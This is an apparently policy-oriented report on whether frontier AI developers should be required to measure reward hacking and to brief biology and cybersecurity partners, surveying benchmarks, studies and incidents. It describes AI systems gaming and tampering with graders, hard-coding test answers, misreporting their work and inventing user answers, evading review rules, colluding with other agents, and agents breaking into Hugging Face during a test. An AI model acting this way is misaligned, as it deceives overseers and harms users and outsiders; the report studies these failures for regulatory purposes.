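# Requiring Frontier AI Developers to Test for Reward Hacking and to Guide Partners in Biology and Cybersecurity

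## What reward hacking is and what has been proposed

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is getting a high score on a task in a way its designer did not intend, instead of doing the task. In artificial intelligence the score comes from a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, and graders usually check something narrower than what the designer wants. For example, a designer who wants code that works may grade it with a set of tests, which check only whether the code gives the right answers on the cases in the set. For years the best-known examples of reward hacking were curiosities from games and simulations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts several cases, including a boat that drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race. In 2025 frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose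 models, began to report the same behaviour in models they were selling to programmers.

Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models, test them before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. METR, a research nonprofit, studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, and in 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, tests models for deception and sabotage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates models for the federal government and works on measurement methods. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some buyers are partners, who use a model for work in which an unnoticed failure could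 do serious harm.

### Two cases from 2025

OpenAI (2025) described one case in the system card for its models o3 and o4-mini. METR had asked o3 to make an operation on a graphics processor run faster. In 5 of 24 experiments, the model tampered with the scoring function, for example by patching the calls to the timer so that they recorded a minimal runtime regardless of the program's actual speed. METR estimated that reward hacking occurred in roughly 1% of attempts across all its tasks, but the rate on this task was about 21%, so any single figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

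The other case comes from a transcript of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company published in its Claude 4 system card. The task was to write a function that computes integrals, and Anthropic had planted a bug in the fourth test so that no correct program could pass. Claude 3.7 first wrote a correct general solution. When the fourth test kept failing, it added lines that recognised all four test inputs and returned the expected values. In its closing summary, it listed these special cases among the program's features. *Reward Hacking* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the popular version, which omits the planted bug and the general solution. In that version, Anthropic asked for a program that could solve a broad class of mathematical problems, checked it on four examples, and got a program that returned the right answers only for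 those four.

The planted bug made the task impossible to complete honestly, and the model cheated after first trying to do the work honestly. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude 3.7 described the same sequence, in which the model tried several times to write a general solution, failed repeatedly, and then wrote a special case for the troublesome test. User testing missed this behaviour, which was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts.

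The o3 and Claude cases call for different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, distinguishes reward gaming, in which the grader rewards the wrong behaviour, from reward tampering, in which the system interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better grader can in principle fix gaming, but tampering may require more secure software and hardware around the grader. Claude's hard-coded answers are gaming, and o3's altered timer is tampering. The boundary is not always clear, however. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments, and acknowledges that the line between them is fuzzy.

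### How training strengthens cheating

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A developer gives the model a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader, such as a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and the grader scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. ARI compares this to teaching a dog to sit, where a treat at the end reinforces everything that led up to it. If the grader checks only whether the tests pass, the algorithm reinforces an undetected cheat as much as an honest repair.

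Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard task, of which 4 are honest repairs, 8 disable the tests, and 88 fail. The grader passes 12 attempts, so two thirds of the behaviour that training strengthens is cheating, and the model begins the next round more inclined to cheat. The risk is greatest on hard tasks because honest successes are rare there. If the grader had caught the 8 and scored them zero, training would have strengthened only the repairs.

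Developers cannot expect to eliminate reward hacking by writing a perfect grader. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal treatment of the problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, R, with an imperfect proxy, R̃, and call the proxy unhackable if raising the expected score under R̃ can never lower the expected score under R. They proved that, over the set of all possible policies, including randomised ones, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant and so does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. Because the theorem covers every possible behaviour, including many that no real model would find, it does not predict how often a given grader will fail, but it does suggest that a law should not require an unhackable grader.

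Experiments also suggest that reinforcement learning makes reward hacking more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning. All four gamed their tasks more often afterward, with relative increases of 32% to 170%, so a model that had gamed 10% of tasks would then game between 13% and 27%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the complicated tasks to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed smaller models through training in an environment where cheating was possible. After fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning, one model's hacking rate on a separate set of programming problems rose from 0.03 to 0.38.

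Developers who look for the problem can reduce it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that reconnected their workspace to the code-hosting site GitHub to fetch the published fix, and reports that an improved blocker effectively eliminated this behaviour. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated "hack agent" that attacked the training environments, which the developer repaired until the agent found no more exploits. Both results rely on the developers' own inspection. The problem can also arise outside reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a pneumonia-detection system, trained by ordinary supervised learning, that picked out scans from hospitals with more pneumonia patients.

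### Whose intent counts

Counting reward hacks requires a definition, and definitions differ. Anthropic's covers behaviour that technically satisfies the rules of a task but violates its purpose. This fits Claude's hard-coded answers better than o3's altered timer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ask whether the developers or users intended the action and whether it scores highly. They also note that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training, while others include exploits by a finished model. A duty meant to protect customers needs the broader definition.

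CAISI's definition of cheating, given by Hamin and Edelman in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, is exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". A companion NIST page adds that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. An action can count even if no instruction forbade it and the model could not have known it was unwelcome. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, relies more on written limits, defining cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules prohibit. Like CAISI, AISI uses the label without implying deceptive intent.

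CAISI's own mistakes show that these tests can give different results. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI admits that it did not tell models to use the specified vulnerability on one set of cybersecurity tasks. Some models crashed the server by other means, which defeated the purpose of the evaluation but broke no stated rule. The same instructions forbade models to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, so a model that downloaded the source code broke a rule, even though CAISI considered this reasonable and it was consistent with the evaluation's purpose.

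A third possibility is to ask what the model understood. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* says that current models probably recognise that their hacks go against the user's wishes. That may be right, but it would be hard to prove in individual cases. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often called it permitted, possibly through genuine misunderstanding. They also often had not mentioned the cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

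A legal text therefore has to say whether the evaluator's intent or the model's determines what counts as reward hacking. If it does not, a developer can leave out every case in which the model might have misunderstood, and its published rate will not be comparable with other developers' rates. The evaluator's intent is more workable for a duty to measure, provided the evaluator writes down what counts as a legitimate solution before the test, so that the definition cannot be changed to suit the results. As NIST acknowledges, whether a model will disregard what a user plainly meant is still an important question for real-world use.

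### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do, while a propensity is what it tends to do without being told to. For example, in one set of tests Apollo instructed o3 to sabotage another AI system. The OpenAI system card explains that the results measure how well o3 could carry out sabotage, not whether it was inclined to.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the distinction between capability and propensity mathematically. In the standard model, borrowed from educational testing, a system of capability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. More capability therefore never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, θ instead measures the strength of the tendency, and they multiply a rising curve by a falling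 one, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), with a scaling factor. Success is then likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. An investor, for example, can fail by being too cautious or not cautious enough. For the four propensities they tested, capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone. Reward hacking was not among the four, but it would presumably need only the upper limit, in which case the formula reduces to a single falling curve.

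Most safety testing has nevertheless measured capability, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) both observe. NIST's overview of CAISI's testing (2026) lists general capability evaluations and assessments of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, alongside tests of how well agents resist attack. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes one propensity assessment, on honesty, and calls it an initial step. One reason is that developers' safety policies set capability thresholds. Anthropic designs most of the evaluations under its policy to show that a model falls below such a threshold, and testers do not need to measure a model's tendency to do something dangerous if the model cannot do it.

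Propensity is also harder to measure because it varies with the circumstances. On programming tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, Claude Sonnet 4 hacked in 51% of cases when given only the task and in 7% when told to report faulty tests instead of hard-coding answers. The same instruction barely changed Claude 3.7's rate, which was 78% without it and 80% with it.

Capability scores cannot replace the missing measurements. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that a model's general capability was largely unrelated to its tendency to take unsafe actions, and AISI found no clear relationship between capability and attempted cheating. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) held that judging the likelihood of harm requires assessing both capability and tendency, and called the science of both nascent. Its 2026 successor calls this science "not fully mature".

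### The two duties and their forerunners

The testing duty would require frontier developers to measure and disclose how often their models reward hack. The natural measure is a reward hacking rate, the share of attempts on stated tasks, under stated conditions, that are judged to be reward hacking. The guidance duty would require developers to tell certain partners about a model's known failures, how to detect them and how to limit the harm.

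The requirement would apply to high-consequence partnerships, in which an organisation uses a developer's model for work in biology or cybersecurity where an undetected failure could do serious harm. In biology, a vaccine maker might have a model propose proteins and screen them with software that predicts toxicity. A model that exploited a fault in the software could deliver a toxic candidate that passed the screen. In cybersecurity, an electricity company might have a model repair flaws in its control systems, and the model could make a security test pass by switching off the check. Hamin and Edelman found similar behaviour in CAISI's coding tests, where models commented out assertions, the lines that verify a result. The harm can also reach outsiders. Rogero recounts that OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test.

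ARI's paper of June 2025 contains an earlier set of proposals. Its seven responses fall into four groups.

| Group | Response | What ARI proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Third-party audits | Encourage or mandate independent testing, with standard practices and accreditation for auditors |
| Disclosure | Transparency | Encourage standardised public reports on intended behaviour, limitations and observed reward hacking, with confidential reports to federal bodies where findings are sensitive |
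| Disclosure | Whistleblower protections | Protect employees who raise concerns |
| Disclosure | Incident reporting | Set up confidential channels, within firms and to federal bodies, for failures found in use or in adversarial testing |
| Capacity | State capacity | Fund CAISI to design evaluations and set standards for them, and hire AI experts into government |
| Capacity | Public research | Pay universities and nonprofits to develop ways of detecting and reducing bad behaviour |
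| Incentives | Tax credits | Lower the cost of robustness testing, alignment research and preparedness planning |

The groups overlap a little, since money for CAISI would pay for test design and ARI hopes that accreditation will create competitive pressure to submit to audits. The testing duty combines the audit and transparency proposals and makes them stricter, since ARI would only "encourage" public reporting and asks for instances of reward hacking, not a rate. None of the seven proposals matches the guidance duty. ARI comes closest when it notes that medical devices must meet a sterility standard of one failure in a million, and asks what standard should apply to AI in national infrastructure, where a model might conceal its own failures. It does not propose a figure.

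## Deciding whether the risk justifies a requirement

A compulsory test takes up every frontier developer's time and money, so a legislator should first look for evidence that reward hacking does real damage and that developers will not deal with it unless required to. Until 2026 there was little evidence of damage. In cases like the two from 2025, a model spoiled a test result and an evaluator noticed. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems to try to get a passing score.

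### The Hugging Face incident

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent (a model with tools for acting on a computer) has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To find out the most its models could do, it left off many of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products and relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to contain the models. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar scale. The internal model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and did not intend to release, did most of the damage.

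Some of the tasks had no solution because the specified weakness could not be exploited. This was unintentional, and nobody knew exactly which tasks were affected. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to use the board.

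OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is based on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators estimate that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched communicated this way, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some agents also reached the internet through the shared service. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and July 13, they gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and copied some private data and code.

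Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to obtain the flags. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also inspect the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They spent most of their later effort making false solutions look genuine, including trying to alter the records of their own actions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's technical report describes the motive as a search for solutions online. On either account, the agents were trying to score well. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the grader never checked the method and would have accepted the flags they already had.

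OpenAI had several early warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage of the software service. The security team rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders of that response did not know what the board was or why it mattered, and by July 8 agents had built another. Hugging Face announced a security breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents only on July 20, nine days after the intrusion began and almost eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs. It made its role public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI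 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the delay as a failure both to recognize the problem and to act, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded to some of the early signals.

Training is part of the explanation. OpenAI found that one agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, had exploited a fault in the test setup, copied the hidden original and received a high reward. Training then strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI searched the chains of thought from a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July.

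This finding is relevant to a testing duty because a developer that tracked the reward hacking rate during training could have seen the rise before the model attacked anyone. But OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and still discovered the rise only in retrospect, and its monitors did not cover the July evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though a company tends to make optimistic estimates of this kind when it already knows what to look for. A duty to measure would have helped only if the measurements had covered the right runs and looked for the right kind of cheating.

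OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by an unlucky combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. The combination may be rare, but the individual causes are not. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot ensure that every problem in a large training run is solvable as intended, and developers encourage persistence because customers want it. UK AISI saw a milder version of this behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model kept trying, eventually running code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems and set off a security alert. No harm resulted. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* also described unauthorised online actions by agents in a British safety evaluation.

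The incident supports a duty to measure reward hacking in models that a developer uses internally, starting in training. A rule that required a reward hacking rate only at release would not have covered the internal model, since OpenAI never planned to release it. However, stronger isolation would have prevented the break-in whatever the models' tendencies. The incident also gives some support to a duty to disclose the conditions of a test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly those instructions set the limits of the task.

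### Whether cheating carries over to worse conduct

The case for making developers measure reward hacking is much stronger if learning to cheat makes a model behave worse in general, because the reward hacking rate is then a warning sign of harms that the test doesn't cover. If a model that cheats on programming tests otherwise behaves well, reward hacking is mostly a quality defect that buyers can treat like any other bug.

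*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this, conducted at Anthropic. The researchers took a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and gave it documents describing ways to cheat. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to those cheats. They did not train it to do anything else wrong. Once the model had learned to cheat, it behaved worse on unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for a tool that detects reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear better behaved than it was. Standard safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misconduct in place when it worked as an agent.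 The researchers could largely prevent cheating from leading to other misconduct by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, similarly found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Such carry-over would matter particularly for the guidance duty, because a biology partner may well connect a model to software that scores its output. A model that had learned to chase scores could behave differently there than it did in the developer's own safety tests.

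Other researchers have found the same effect, though less consistently. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned from examples of fairly harmless cheating and then cheated more often on tasks where doing so required serious harm and evading oversight. At AISI, Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up the MacDiarmid experiment outside Anthropic's production training. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, reports only "some" misalignment, so the result should not be overstated. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, built to observe reward hacking as it develops. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers had expected. They suspect their choice of model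 was the reason, because the Qwen 3 family tended not to carry cheating from one programming problem to another, while OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models did so much more readily.

In all the clear demonstrations, researchers set out to produce a model that cheats, by supplying descriptions of the cheats, choosing vulnerable tasks or training on examples. Developers try to prevent cheating, and they repair faulty tasks when they find them. The released models in the low-harm study, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, cheated on fewer than 10% of the tasks that required serious harm, although the study notes that they may have recognised the test. The experiments therefore establish that cheating can carry over, but not how often it does so in models that people buy.

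There is some evidence that at least the starting point arises without deliberate effort. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that infers what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match, and it has observed versions of several frontier models reasoning about the grader without special prompting. In the July incident, agents using an internal OpenAI model spent days trying to deceive a grader, although OpenAI had not set out to train a model to cheat.

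The differences between model families may matter more to a legislator than the average result. If Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS respond so differently to similar training, nobody can infer from experiments on one developer's model how another's will behave. That is a reason to test each model and to be cautious about any law that treats carry-over as settled.

### How cheating spreads between agents

The experiments above examined models working alone, but the agents in July shared a message board. METR and Redwood found that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was under way, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical, but many joined anyway on the grounds that the research was useful to everyone on the board. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because it had no permission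 to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

The group also got further than its members could have alone. METR and Redwood Research attribute this partly to agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. Some agents recruited others for this work, looking for those with little budget left and sometimes pressing them hard.

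The transcripts cannot show how much of the cheating the board caused, because most of the agents that joined it were already stuck on impossible tasks. But the incident reveals a gap in the testing duty as people usually imagine it. A developer could test agents one at a time and accurately report a low rate of cheating, while a customer who ran the same model in a team saw much worse behavior. Customers do run models in teams, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way.

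### Cheating in ordinary use

None of this evidence comes from paying customers. Transluce, a research group that studies AI behaviour, came closer in August 2026 with *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which analysed about 8,600 records of programmers working with AI agents. Some records came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The researchers looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, and for overselling, in which it leads the user to think that the work is more complete or better tested than it is. One model judged each session against a written rubric, and a second model challenged every finding of severe misconduct, meaning misconduct that was flagrant or had serious consequences.

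| Sessions | Behaviour | Any case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |

In one severe case, an agent removed a project rule that required a human reviewer to approve any change, merged its own unreviewed code, and then restored the rule. In another, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up an answer to each question and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user found out only after noticing that nobody had asked them any questions.

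At a severe rate of about 2%, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a week would see about 20 severe cases of each kind every week. However, a single user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, almost half the total, possibly because that user's unusually detailed rules gave the agents more to break. Most of the public sessions used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. The two behaviours also overlap with reward hacking but are not the same as it, since an agent may exaggerate its success after a legitimate attempt fails.

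Transluce's own sessions had almost no severe cases. The study cannot establish why, because the two groups used different models for different work. Transluce's staff may have supervised their agents more closely, given them easier tasks, or had fewer formal checks for an agent to evade. The gap between the groups is larger than most reported gaps between models, which suggests that the circumstances of use matter a great deal. This supports the guidance duty, because partners in biology and cybersecurity need to know about any ways of working that reduce severe cases nearly to zero.

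### Evidence that the problem is shrinking

A developer opposing the requirement could reasonably point out that the July agents ran without the protections that customers get. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Using the system prompt and harness of its commercial products (the standing instructions and software that surround the model) could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system, in which one model checks another's risky actions, on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

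If these results hold up, they greatly reduce the risk to ordinary customers. But OpenAI describes them as preliminary, and the 100-fold figure comes without the underlying rates. A customer running thousands of tasks would still have a real problem if the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%, but might not if it fell from 1% to 0.01%. A partner that builds its own harness also can't assume the same protection. For the developer's own research, the result is almost an argument for the duty, because OpenAI deliberately left these protections off and will have reason to do so again whenever it wants to measure a model's full capability.

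The newest models also cheat less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Independent evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven best results all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest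 rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These are the strongest figures against a new requirement, since they come from an outside tester and show that a developer can build a very capable model that seldom cheats. They are less conclusive about any single model. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one of the 25 scenarios and never on the others would score 0.8%, and that average would not show whether the cheating was a trivial lapse or a consistent failure in one kind of work.

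Other tests give worse results for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on tasks that contain deliberate opportunities to cheat. On one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also misreported what its own code did in some runs that at first looked honest. The post presents these results as tentative, based on a couple of days' work. Even so, a model that behaves better when told it is being tested can have a lower cheating rate in tests than in ordinary use.

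A lower rate can also conceal worse cases. Rogero argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. For example, OpenAI's investigation found that during one of the training runs behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat while the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The improvement is also recent. In results that UK AISI published in July, five OpenAI and Anthropic models attempted to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of cybersecurity runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 12.6% was slightly worse than the 11.4% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so progress from one model to the next has not been steady. AISI's tests differ from Gray Swan's, so comparing the two sets of figures cannot show a trend. A few good months give little reason to assume that rates will stay low, but they are a reason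 to design the duty so that it places little burden on a developer with consistently low rates.

### Whether commercial pressure is enough

The economic argument against a requirement is that developers already have a strong commercial reason to fix reward hacking. Customers who pay for working software do not want a model that cheats, so a developer whose models cheat will lose customers to one whose models do not. Evidence from two developers supports this argument. Anthropic has published reward hacking rates without any law requiring it. In its April 2026 model card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible programming problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When instructed not to cheat, Mythos Preview cheated on 20.0% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%. The July incident seriously disrupted OpenAI's model development. The company paused reinforcement learning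 on the models it was preparing for release, moved staff to safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run.

Buyers can also investigate for themselves. Cursor, which sells a programming tool built on these models, audited how they solve tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs that people have since fixed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed off the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score dropped sharply.

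Cursor's audit shows that the market can expose reward hacking, since a commercial buyer found the problem and published it. The market still works badly, because developers advertise benchmark scores and customers compare them. Until someone does such an audit, a model that looks up the answers appears better than one that doesn't, and competition rewards the cheating. *The Double-Edged Sword of Code RL* (2026) reports that METR, after testing GPT-5.6 Sol, declined to stand behind its own scores for the model's performance on long tasks. An ordinary buyer is unlikely to get a reliable measurement if a specialist evaluator cannot.

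Commercial pressure depends on customers noticing bad work, and reward hacking produces bad work that looks good. The user with the sixteen invented answers noticed because they were so blatant. Users would discover subtler cases in Transluce's records, such as a claim that tests had passed when nobody had run them, only by checking. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute for checking, since AISI found that models often failed to admit their cheating when questioned. Programmers at least have tests and colleagues to catch errors. A laboratory that waits months to learn whether a proposed protein works has much weaker feedback, so it puts much less pressure on the developer.

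Gray Swan's results suggest that commercial pressure is also uneven. If customers reliably punished cheating, models that cheat in more than half of their test runs would probably not be on the market. Some buyers may have chosen these models for price or speed, knowing the risk, but before December they had no common set of independent figures to consult. Commercial pressure may become more effective now that they have one, which is a reason to publish such figures whether or not the law requires it.

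Testing by an outside company such as Gray Swan, which can test 20 released models and publish the results, also narrows the case for requiring developers to do the same. But Gray Swan can test only the models it can get access to. It could not have tested the internal model that attacked Hugging Face, or seen cheating increase during that model's training. Hugging Face also could not have protected itself by choosing a different supplier, because the model that attacked it was not for sale.

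## Choosing how to measure reward hacking

The same model can have a reward hacking rate near zero on one benchmark and near 100% on another. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on two existing benchmarks. The models cheated in 78% to 100% of tasks on one and in at most 2% on the other. Both results can be correct, because nobody can pass the first benchmark's tasks honestly, while most of the second's have honest solutions. A duty to test therefore has to specify the kind of task. It also has to specify the detection method, because every method misses some hacks or flags some honest work.

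### Tasks that only cheating can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used programming tasks that could not be passed honestly, so any pass was a cheat. The tasks came from two established sets, LiveCodeBench, which has contest problems, and SWE-bench, which has real faults in large open-source projects. A language model changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version it altered a single expected answer, and in the "conflicting" version it added a second test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers told the models being tested to follow the written description, to stop and report any faulty test, and not to edit the tests.

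Each version has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks, and the researchers tested eight models on them. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised the test, or redefined "equals" so every comparison returned true.

This method needs no judge, but it can still err. A faulty alteration may leave a task passable, so the researchers ran the altered SWE-bench tests against the real fix and against an empty one, and discarded up to 8.8% of them. The method also counts a model as honest if it tries to cheat and fails. The post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* objects that impossible tasks show whether models exploit bad specifications, not whether they exploit realistic challenges. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025)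 adds that a user would arguably want a model to correct a wrong test. But developers do set impossible tasks by accident, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. Impossible tasks are a reasonable way to test what a model does when it is stuck, but they don't reliably predict how often it will cheat in ordinary work.

### Hidden tests

Another approach is to show the model some of the tests and hide the rest. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 tasks that each require a complete program, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. The score, Δ, is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

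OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source tool OpenCode all got nearly full marks on the visible tests. The gaps between visible and hidden test scores were largest on long programs, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. In one run, Codex was supposed to write a compiler but instead stored the right outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Codex had written a real compiler earlier in the run, but the search procedure did not select it because it scored only 53% on the visible tests.

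Such exploits were rare. Far more often, a model wrote features that worked separately but failed together, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that this is not deliberate reward hacking, but they still count it in their gap between visible and hidden test scores. The distinction may not matter to a buyer, since the software fails either way, but it should matter to a regulator who wants a reward hacking rate. The gap mixes cheating with unfinished work, and it measures a difference in scores rather than the share of attempts that involved cheating.

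Hidden tests also miss some shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues found three solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 that did not solve the general problem but passed both sets of tests. They also found honest solutions that failed one hidden test because the code was slow or overlooked an unusual case.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, moved the shortcut from the tests into the data. They asked seven agents to build models that predict a value from a table. In one of their three tasks, the rows come in groups, such as several readings from one device, and the target is

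y = βᵀx + b + noise,

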